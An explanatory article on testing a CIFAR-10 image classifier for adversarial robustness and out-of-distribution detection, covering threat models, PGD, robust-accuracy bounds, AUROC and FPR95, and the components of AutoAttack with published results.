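# Testing one image classifier with AutoAttack and for out-of-distribution detection

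## Altered images and unfamiliar images: the two failures being tested

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs used in much of this research, has ten classes, including airplane, bird and truck. Developers train a network on 50,000 labelled images and then test it on 10,000 new ones. The share it labels correctly is its clean accuracy. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a clean accuracy of 99.5%.

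Clean accuracy doesn't cover two kinds of input. The first is an image that someone has deliberately altered, too slightly for a person to notice, which the network may then mislabel. The second is an image that belongs to none of the network's ten classes, such as a picture of an apple or a mountain, which the network may still label as one of the ten with high confidence. Researchers call these unfamiliar images out-of-distribution (OOD), and images like the training data in-distribution (ID). They usually measure resistance to alteration as robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. For unfamiliar images, they measure how well a score computed from the network separates ID from OOD.

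Both failures start from the same arithmetic. A classifier with $K$ classes takes an image $x$ as a list of numbers between 0 and 1 (for CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 3,072 numbers) and computes $K$ raw scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, the logits. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\hat p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

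These probabilities add up to 1 over the known classes, so there is no probability left for "none of these". The exponential also turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. With ten classes, a logit that is 3 higher than nine equal others gets a probability of 0.69, and one that is 5 higher gets 0.94. A network can produce gaps like that even when the picture contains nothing recognisable. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

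### What an attacker may change

Robustness is meaningful only relative to a threat model, which specifies the changes an attacker may make to an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which makes it impossible for any classifier to be robust. The allowed changes nearly always form a ball around the original image, so the attacker may add any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, provided the pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

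Two versions are standard for CIFAR-10. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm with $\varepsilon = 8/255$, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can change by up to 8 of the 255 steps in which image files store brightness. Under the $\ell_2$ norm with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker can then change every number by about 2.3 steps, or change a single number by 127 and leave the rest alone. Each limit therefore allows some changes that the other forbids, so a robust accuracy means little unless its norm and $\varepsilon$ are reported with it.

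Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set these budgets in *RobustBench* for their public leaderboard of robust models. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, they use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255. The budgets are meant to keep the true label the same everywhere inside the ball. They acknowledge that resisting such small changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since rotations and colour shifts, for instance, mostly fall outside the ball.

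A threat model should also specify what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or build the attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. When Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their robust CIFAR-10 networks directly, its accuracy fell to 50.0%. Its accuracy was 64.2% when they computed the same attack on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% when they computed it on a copy with ordinary training. RobustBench assumes a white-box attacker, which is the cautious choice because the weights may not stay secret.

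The attack in those experiments was projected gradient descent (PGD), still the basis of most white-box attacks. It needs a loss $L$, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class $y$ a low probability. From a random point in the ball, it repeats one update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The gradient shows, for each pixel value, which direction raises the loss, and the attack moves every value by a step $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then puts back whatever has left the ball. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, a budget of 8, a step of 2 and a random start at 103. If the gradient keeps pointing up, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. (For an $\ell_2$ ball the attack rescales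 the gradient instead of taking signs, and the projection shortens the whole change.)

PGD tries to maximize a loss that has many local maxima, so it could get stuck at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who relies only on gradients won't do much better than PGD.

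The same paper gave the standard defence its standard form. Ordinary training picks the weights that minimise the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss inside each ball:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is training against it. In practice, the developer runs a few PGD steps on each batch of images, replaces the originals with the altered images, and updates the weights as usual. The theorem that would justify this shortcut assumes an exact solution to the inner problem and a smoother function than real networks compute. The worst-case loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

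Training for robustness reduced accuracy on unaltered images. The robust CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of them correctly, while the wide architecture in those experiments reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Robust models have since improved on both unaltered and attacked images. The most robust of the 98 $\ell_\infty$ CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel took from RobustBench has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an accuracy under attack of 75.28%.

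### Robust accuracy and its two bounds

That last number isn't quite the robust accuracy. For $n$ test images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the definition is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the label is right and 0 when it's wrong. Because of the minimum, an image counts toward robust accuracy only if the label is right for every $\delta$ in the ball. The ball includes $\delta = 0$, which leaves the image unchanged, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

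Checking every possible change to an image is infeasible. Even with whole brightness steps, each of the 3,072 numbers in one test image has up to 17 settings at a budget of 8, so the number of candidates has about 3,780 digits. A cleverer method uses the structure of the network. Most networks consist of linear operations and ReLUs, which are units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If you know which ReLUs are active, the whole network is linear and the question becomes easy. But $n$ ReLUs can have $2^n$ patterns of activity, which is about $10^{90}$ for a network with 300 of them.

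Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is guaranteed to be fast on all of them. Their solver still proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each by skipping most of the splitting, but image classifiers are far bigger. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), hard instances often remain infeasible within a reasonable compute budget, despite years of progress on exact verifiers.

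In practice, people therefore bound robust accuracy from two sides. An attack gives an upper bound. If PGD finds a bad $\delta$, the image is certainly not robust. If it finds none, either none exists or the search missed it, and accuracy under attack counts both cases as successes. On their CIFAR-10 network, Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy with a single gradient step, 50.0% with seven PGD steps and 45.8% with twenty. The network's true robust accuracy was the same in all three tests, at or below 45.8%.

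A certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Interval bound propagation, the simplest kind, passes the range of allowed values for each pixel through the network layer by layer to get a range for every logit. If the bottom of the correct class's range is above the top of every other class's range, this proves that no allowed change can alter the label. The ranges grow looser at each layer, though, so the check also fails on many images that are robust.

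The gap between the two bounds depends heavily on how the network was trained. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network for certification. At 8/255, they could certify 35.84% of images, and 36.69% survived AutoAttack, so the network's robust accuracy is known to within a percentage point. The adversarially trained network that served as its teacher did better under attack, at 41.99%, but the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within its limit of 1,000 seconds, and the researchers put its certified accuracy at about zero. For the teacher, the lower bound is therefore uninformative and should not be taken as evidence of weakness.

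The certifiable network also had much lower clean accuracy than the teacher, at 53.69% against 73.55%. That partly explains why the leaderboards rank models by accuracy under attack. Croce and colleagues leave certificates out of RobustBench because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially in models that weren't trained for certification. Every figure on the leaderboard is therefore an upper bound on robustness, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack used.

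### Scoring unfamiliar images

A system usually detects unfamiliar images by comparing a detection score $S(x)$, which should be high for ID images and low for OOD ones, with a threshold $\tau$. It accepts an image when $S(x) \ge \tau$ and otherwise rejects it, perhaps by handing it to a person. The baseline score, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability, $S(x) = \max_k \hat p_k(x)$. It requires no extra computation, because the classifier already produces these probabilities.

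Given the 91% confidence on random noise, this may look like a poor choice. But a detector needs only the order of the scores to be right, and their size doesn't matter. The usual measure of order is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves. It has a simpler reading as a probability:

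$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\left(S(x_{\text{in}}) > S(x_{\text{out}})\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\left(S(x_{\text{in}}) = S(x_{\text{out}})\right)$$

where $x_{\text{in}}$ is a random ID image and $x_{\text{out}}$ a random OOD image. Suppose three ID images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two OOD images score 0.7 and 0.3. That makes six pairs. The images at 0.9 and 0.8 beat both OOD images, which gives four correct pairs; the one at 0.6 beats 0.3 and loses to 0.7. Five of six pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Papers often multiply by 100.

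In the noise experiment, real digits mostly got even higher confidence than the noise, and the AUROC was 0.90. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 0.95 with a CIFAR-10 classifier and photographs of scenes as the OOD images, though the average confidence on the scenes was still 72%. Telling digits from typeset letters was harder, with an AUROC of 0.85.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed system uses only one. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of ID images pass, so lower is better. In the toy example, all three ID images have to pass, so the threshold is 0.6. The OOD image at 0.7 also passes, which makes FPR95 50%. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced an early detector called ODIN, sets its threshold this way, and the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection*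 (2024) gives the same definition.

FPR95 also has a second definition. OpenOOD, the main benchmark suite in this field, treats OOD images as the positive class and gives stranger images higher scores (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *OpenOOD v1.5*). This doesn't affect AUROC, because flipping the sign of the scores and swapping the classes cancel out, but it does affect FPR95. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) explains that OpenOOD's evaluator computes the share of ID images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. In the toy example, catching both OOD images requires a threshold just above 0.7, which also flags the ID image at 0.6, so FPR95 is 33% instead of the 50% given by the other definition. Anyone comparing two papers has to check which definition each one used.

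Both measures also depend on which unfamiliar images the tester picks. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues use a near group (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show objects much like those in CIFAR-10) and a far group of digits, house numbers, textures and places, which is easier to detect. They also had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Otherwise, a detector would have lost points for correctly accepting them.

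### Why one model takes both tests

A classifier in use doesn't get to choose its inputs. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, make the point that checks before deployment cannot anticipate every attack or every kind of unseen data, so a model has to cope with both, or at least recognise when it can't. (The detector is itself a target, since an attacker can alter an OOD image until its score passes.)

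A detector for unfamiliar images cannot replace a robust classifier, because it catches altered images far too unreliably. Gursoy and Mansard tested roughly this on ImageNet by running ten attacks against four ordinary classifiers and measuring how well sixteen detectors could tell the altered images from clean ones. The best detector did better than guessing, but its average AUROC was only between 0.62 and 0.72, depending on the classifier, even though none of the attacks was designed to evade it.

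The definitions suggest why a network can do well on one test and poorly on the other. Robust accuracy depends only on which logit is largest, and only on in-distribution images. A detection score depends on how large the highest probability is, and the detection test doesn't check whether the label is correct. A network could keep every label fixed under attack and still give 99% confidence to every image, including out-of-distribution ones.

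Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, measured robust accuracy and OOD detection on the same CIFAR-10 networks, using an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 for robust accuracy. Outlier exposure, which trains a network to give near-uniform probabilities on an auxiliary set of OOD images, produced the best average AUROC in their comparison on unaltered images, 0.965, but a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 70.4% but lowered AUROC to 0.889, from 0.942 for a network with no special training.

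## How AutoAttack works

A classifier can have high accuracy under attack simply because the attack was weak. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many inflated results to two faults in standard PGD. Its step size is fixed, and its cross-entropy loss can leave it without a usable gradient. They add that most papers tested their defences only with PGD or a weaker variant.

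AutoAttack runs two versions of an improved PGD, then FAB, which looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and finally Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The settings are the same for every network, so nobody has to tune the attack, and bad tuning can't make a network look more robust than it is.

### Auto-PGD

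In standard PGD, the user picks one step size for the whole run. A large step crosses the ball quickly but keeps overshooting good points, while a small one may never get far from where it started. PGD keeps this step size whether it has 20 iterations or 1,000, and whether or not the loss is still rising. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so the number of iterations is a poor guide to how strong a PGD attack is.

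Auto-PGD (APGD) needs only the number of iterations. It starts with a step size of $\eta = 2\varepsilon$, the full width of the ball, and halves it when progress stalls. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, each iteration computes two points:

$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^k)\right)\right)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^k + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^k) + 0.25\,(x^k - x^{k-1})\right)$$

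The point $z^{k+1}$ is where an ordinary PGD step would land. Auto-PGD goes three quarters of the way to that point and adds a quarter of its previous move. This momentum term matters most early, when the steps are large.

The pixel in the PGD example had a value of 100, a budget of 8 and a start at 103. With Auto-PGD, the first step size is 16. If the gradient points up, the first step goes to 119, and the projection cuts that to 108. Auto-PGD has no earlier move to use in this step. If the gradient then points down, plain PGD with the same step size would move from 108 to 92, the other end of the range. Auto-PGD moves down by 12, which is three quarters of that distance, and up by 1.25, which is a quarter of its last move from 103 to 108, so it lands on 97.25.

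At certain checkpoints, the algorithm looks back over the iterations since the previous checkpoint. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the updates raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the previous checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition catches runs in which the loss rises and falls with no overall increase. For example, the loss could repeatedly rise a little on four updates and drop back on the fifth, which would still pass the 75% test.

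Whenever Auto-PGD halves the step size, it also returns to the point with the highest loss so far. Smaller steps can only search a small neighbourhood, so it makes sense to search around the best point found.

The intervals between checkpoints get shorter as the run goes on. If $d_j$ is the length of the $j$-th interval as a share of all iterations, then

$$d_1 = 0.22, \qquad d_{j+1} = \max(0.06,\; d_j - 0.03)$$

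With 100 iterations, the first interval lasts 22 iterations. Each later interval is three iterations shorter, down to a minimum of six, so the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The initial step size stays unchanged at the first checkpoint only if at least 17 of the 22 updates raised the loss. If the step size were halved at every checkpoint, it would end at $\varepsilon/128$. For a budget of 8/255, it would fall from 16 brightness steps to a sixteenth of a brightness step.

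A larger iteration budget lengthens the whole schedule, including the early phase of long steps. Croce and Hein's loss curves show this effect, as the loss rose more slowly at first with more iterations but ended higher. PGD with momentum levelled off at a lower loss with all seven step sizes they tried.

Croce and Hein also compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (with and without momentum, at three step sizes each) on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness. Using the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy further than the best of the six on 32 networks. Where Auto-PGD did worse, the best attack was mostly PGD with a constant step of $2\varepsilon$, which did badly on most other networks. They suspect that the defences where Auto-PGD did worse distort the loss so much that following the gradient hardly helps, and that such large steps work as a kind of random search.

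### Why the cross-entropy gradient can vanish

A better step size is no use when there is no gradient to follow. Write $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for the logits, $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the softmax probabilities and $y$ for the correct class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\left(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\right)$$

Each wrong class raises its own logit and lowers the correct one, with a weight equal to that wrong class's probability. These probabilities sum to $1 - p_y$, so the correct logit's total weight is $-(1 - p_y)$. If the network gives the correct class a probability close to 1, all these weights are close to zero.

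For example, four classes with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0 have probabilities 0.862, 0.117, 0.016 and 0.006. If the first class is correct, its logit's gradient gets a weight of −0.138 and the runner-up's gets 0.117. These weights are easily large enough for an attack to use.

A developer could multiply all the logits by 100 by scaling the last layer. The logits become (500, 300, 100, 0). Their order stays the same for every image, so the network gives the same labels and has the same robust accuracy. But the second-highest logit is now 200 below the highest, so its class has a probability of $e^{-200}$, or about $10^{-87}$. Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, whose smallest positive value is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores a zero instead. The correct class gets a probability of exactly 1, all four weights are zero, and so is the gradient for every pixel value. PGD takes the sign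 of the gradient, which is also zero, so the image doesn't change.

A gap of about 104 between logits is enough to cause this underflow in 32-bit arithmetic. Rounding causes errors at a much smaller gap of about 17, above which the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1. Its weight in the gradient then becomes zero, while the other classes keep their tiny weights. As a result, the computed gradient no longer pushes the correct logit down, though it still pushes the wrong ones up. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) identify underflow and rounding as key reasons why cross-entropy attacks overestimate robustness.

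This is one form of gradient masking, where a network's gradients vanish or mislead the attack even though adversarial inputs exist. It also occurs in published models, such as a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues. Croce and Hein found that this network's cross-entropy gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, but the same algorithm lowered it to 41.16% with a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change any predicted class, also made ordinary PGD far more effective.

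### The DLR loss

The scale-free loss is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR. One can build it from the simplest measure of how close an attack is to success, the gap $z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i$ between the correct logit and the best of the others. The gap is positive while the label is right and negative once it's wrong, and adding a constant to every logit doesn't affect it. With its sign reversed, so that higher is better for the attacker, this is a loss that Carlini and Wagner had introduced earlier. It still grows with the scale of the logits, however. Croce and Hein divide it by another gap, which grows at the same rate:

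$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ is the largest logit and $z_{(3)}$ the third largest. If the denominator used the second largest logit instead of the third, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign whenever the classifier's prediction is correct, so the loss would stay at −1 and its gradient would be zero.

For logits (5, 3, 1, 0), the loss is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$. For (500, 300, 100, 0), it is $-200/400$, again −0.5. The gradient is also the same, because the factor of 100 cancels before anything can underflow. If the attack moves the logits to (3, 4, 1, 0), the loss becomes $(4-3)/(4-1)$, or about 0.33. A positive loss means that the classifier's prediction is wrong. While the prediction is right, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and the attack can raise it by bringing the runner-up closer to the correct class or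 by pushing the third class further down.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of this loss, which steers the image toward a particular wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x, y) = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)})}$$

The denominator has to change because $t$ may itself be the third-placed class, and then the old ratio would stay at −1 for as long as the label was correct. With the third and fourth logits averaged, the denominator in the example is $5 - 0.5 = 4.5$. The loss is −0.44 when the target is the second class, −0.89 for the third and −1.11 for the fourth. (This form needs at least four classes, and the untargeted one at least three.)

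A targeted attack still succeeds if the image ends up in some other wrong class. The target only guides the search, and in practice it helps a good deal. Croce and Hein compared the untargeted DLR loss, with five random restarts, against one targeted run for each of nine classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack left a lower accuracy on 35 of 36 networks. One of these networks had 48.41% accuracy under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the untargeted attack did better on most networks, but Square Attack was stronger than either.

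Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than adapting the step size did. With cross-entropy, the most successful PGD setting reduced average accuracy over the 43 $\ell_\infty$ networks to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. With the untargeted DLR loss, the averages were 50.47% and 48.53%. The Carlini–Wagner loss was close to DLR on average, at 49.46% under Auto-PGD, but on individual networks it was up to 21 points weaker as an attack and never more than 5 points stronger. The choice of loss hardly mattered on networks trained for $\ell_2$ robustness.

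Yu and colleagues argue that DLR may weaken the attack because it uses only a few of the logits. They return to cross-entropy but first divide the logits by the gap between the largest two. In the example, both (5, 3, 1, 0) and (500, 300, 100, 0) become (2.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0), which gives probabilities far too large to underflow. Their latest version also multiplies the result by a factor derived from their error analysis, and it produced stronger attacks than DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

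AutoAttack still includes a run with plain cross-entropy because the loss is widely used and Croce and Hein found it the most effective one against networks with a random component. Maximising cross-entropy lowers confidence in the correct class as far as possible, so the predicted label is more likely to stay wrong when the network's output varies between evaluations.

### FAB

PGD and Auto-PGD search for any adversarial image inside a ball of fixed size, whereas the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Croce and Hein introduced FAB in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). They designed it around the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal logits.

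For a linear classifier this boundary would be a flat plane, and a formula would give the closest point on it. A neural network isn't linear, but close to any given image it behaves almost as if it were. FAB therefore replaces the boundary between the correct class $y$ and a target class $t$ with a plane, using the gradients at the current image. The estimated distance to that plane is

$$d_t = \frac{|z_t - z_y|}{\|\nabla_x z_t - \nabla_x z_y\|_q}$$

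where $q = 1$ for $\ell_\infty$ changes and $q = 2$ for $\ell_2$ changes. The numerator is how far the target's logit trails the correct one, and the denominator is how fast an attacker can close the gap. If the target is 2 behind and the gradient difference has an $\ell_1$ norm of 80, the estimated distance is 0.025, or about 6.4 brightness steps, which is inside the usual budget of 8. Multiplying the logits by 100 changes both numbers by the same factor, so the distance stays the same.

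One iteration of FAB then goes as follows:

1. It finds the closest point on the plane to the current image, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1, and does the same for the original image.
2. It mixes the two results, with a limit on the weight of the second. The current image is usually closer to the boundary, so the plane is more accurate there. The projection of the original image pulls the search toward smaller changes.
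3. It goes slightly beyond the plane, to have a better chance of crossing the real boundary.
4. If the label has changed, it saves the image if this is the smallest change so far. It then moves 10% of the way back toward the original and continues from there.

After the last iteration, the attack takes three interpolation steps between the best adversarial image and the original to try to shrink the change further. AutoAttack counts the result as a success if the final change is no larger than $\varepsilon$.

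FAB has no step size to choose, and a single run gives an accuracy for every $\varepsilon$, although AutoAttack uses only one $\varepsilon$. FAB depends on gradients, so it can fail when the plane approximates the network poorly nearby.

At each iteration, the original FAB computes the distance to every wrong class and moves toward the nearest. This requires the gradients of all the logits, which is manageable with ten classes but takes too much time and memory with ImageNet's thousand. AutoAttack uses targeted FAB, which fixes one wrong class for each run and needs only the boundary between that class and the correct one. Targeted FAB was also the stronger attack on 29 of the 32 networks for which Croce and Hein could compare the two.

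### Square Attack

The three attacks so far all use gradients, so they may all fail if the gradients are useless. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces an attack that doesn't use them. The attack submits an altered image, reads the class scores and keeps the alteration only if it shrinks the gap between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class. It's a black-box attack, although AutoAttack runs it in a white-box test.

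The $\ell_\infty$ version starts by dividing the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide and randomly shifting each colour channel in each stripe up or down by the full $\varepsilon$. Each later query changes one square at a random position. For each colour channel, the attack adds either $2\varepsilon$ or $-2\varepsilon$ to the whole square and clips the result to the ball. For example, if the original value is 100 and the budget is 8, adding 16 moves a current value of 92 to 108, while a current value of 108 goes to 124 and is clipped back to 108. Except near pure black or white, every value therefore stays at one end of its allowed range, where successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually end up anyway.

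Stripes and squares may look like odd choices, but convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, proved particularly sensitive to both.

The squares shrink over time, for much the same reason that Auto-PGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, the first squares cover 80% of the image, and the attack halves that share at queries 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 × 32 pixels, the squares start at 29 × 29 and end at 4 × 4. (The schedule has two more halvings, at 6,000 and 8,000, because it was meant for 10,000 queries. AutoAttack stops at 5,000.)

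Under the $\ell_2$ norm, all pixels share one budget, so a larger change to some pixels leaves less for the rest. The $\ell_2$ version of the attack picks two random windows, removes the change from one and uses the freed budget to change the other.

### Four attacks, one number

The standard version of AutoAttack runs the attacks in a fixed order. Each targeted attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image, which are all the wrong classes in CIFAR-10. The last column gives the approximate total number of passes for an image on which every attack fails, counting each forward or backward run through the network as one pass.

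| Order | Attack | Runs per image | Length of each run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 1 | 100 iterations | 200 |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | 9 (one per target class) | 100 iterations | 1,800 |
| 3 | Targeted FAB | 9 (one per target class) | 100 iterations | 2,700 |
| 4 | Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The program first classifies the unaltered images and sets aside those the network already gets wrong, which count as failures. It runs the first attack on the rest, removes every image whose label changes, and passes the survivors on to the next attack. The share of the test set still left at the end is the accuracy under AutoAttack:

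$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a}\;\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_k f_k(x_i^{a}) = y_i\right]$$

Here $x_i^a$ is the version of image $i$ that attack $a$ returns, and $a$ ranges over the four attacks plus the unaltered image. The formula checks only these five candidates instead of every image in the ball, so it gives an upper bound on robust accuracy.

Because the minimum is taken for each image separately, the combined accuracy can be lower than the accuracy under any single attack. If one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6, each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but together they leave 40%. The code can also run every attack on every image, which takes longer but shows how each attack does alone. Croce and Hein did this when they re-evaluated 49 published models, and their results for these four CIFAR-10 networks show how much the attacks can differ. Accuracies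 are in percent, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, or 0.031 for Xiao and colleagues.

| Network | Unaltered | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
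| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. The other network in the comparison, from Pang and colleagues, was trained with an alternative to the usual cross-entropy loss and without adversarial training. Its accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy is 89.48%, and on that result alone it would have seemed by far the most robust CIFAR-10 network of its time, but the targeted DLR attack makes it misclassify every image.

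Xiao and colleagues' network defeats a different attack, FAB, which doesn't break a single image. The network's activation function passes on only the largest values in a layer, so a slight change to the image can abruptly switch which values get through. This makes the output jump, and a plane fitted at one point is a poor approximation a short distance away. Square Attack doesn't need the function to be smooth, and it cuts accuracy to 20.44%. Of the 10,000 test images, the gradient attacks break another 194 that survived Square Attack, which lowers the combined figure to 18.50%.

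That figure was still much too high. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy on a sample of 500 images fell to 8.0%.

Across all the models tested, targeted DLR was the most dependable single attack, never more than 12 percentage points behind the best one. At worst, FAB trailed the best attack by about 59 points, Square Attack by about 70 and cross-entropy by about 89. On MNIST, though, Square Attack was best or tied for best on all nine networks.

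Much of AutoAttack adds nothing on an ordinary robust network. In *Less is more?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues measured what each stage contributes on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On a wide adversarially trained network, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy brought the share of wrong labels to 28.6%, and Auto-PGD with targeted DLR raised it to 32.2%. FAB and Square Attack found nothing more, although they raised the average number of passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. On a network that masks its gradients, the two Auto-PGD attacks reached 75.6%, FAB again added nothing, and Square Attack raised the share to 86.5%.

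Melis, Scionis and colleagues recommend a shorter sequence for standard robust models. It would save a lot of computing, but it relies on knowing beforehand that the gradients can be trusted, which is often part of what the tester needs to find out.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, see the fixed pipeline as a limitation because testers can't reduce the computation to get an approximation or add more to tighten the estimate. They assembled new combinations of attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest successful change, and chose them to fit a set number of passes. With 4,000 passes, these combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks under the $\ell_2$ norm and on up to 10 of 13 under $\ell_\infty$. RobustBench still ranks its models with AutoAttack.

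### The standard, "plus" and "rand" versions

"AutoAttack" in a paper normally means the standard version described so far. Croce and Hein's code documentation lists two others, which run different attacks:

| Version | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 1 run | 9 targets | 9 targets | 5,000 queries |
| plus | 5 restarts | 5 untargeted restarts and 9 targets | 5 untargeted restarts and 9 targets | 5,000 queries |
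| rand | 1 run, averaged gradients | 1 untargeted run, averaged gradients | none | none |

The plus version runs the same kind of search but takes more compute. It includes all the standard attacks, so it can't do worse than the standard version, but the gain is usually small when those attacks already give similar results.

The rand version is for classifiers with a random component, such as one that adds noise to each image before labelling it. The network's gradient changes each time it is computed, so rand computes it 20 times at each point and uses the average. FAB is a bad fit because it returns images right at the decision boundary, where a little randomness can restore the correct label. In their own tests of randomised defences, Croce and Hein also used a modified Square Attack that accepted a change if it helped on average over 20 forward passes. The rand version in the code omits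 this attack, so it has no alternative if the averaged gradients are also misleading.

The standard version of AutoAttack switched to targeted DLR and targeted FAB in August 2020, so earlier results may come from a different set of attacks. Since September 2021, the code has included automatic checks that flag some networks for which the standard version may be unsuitable.

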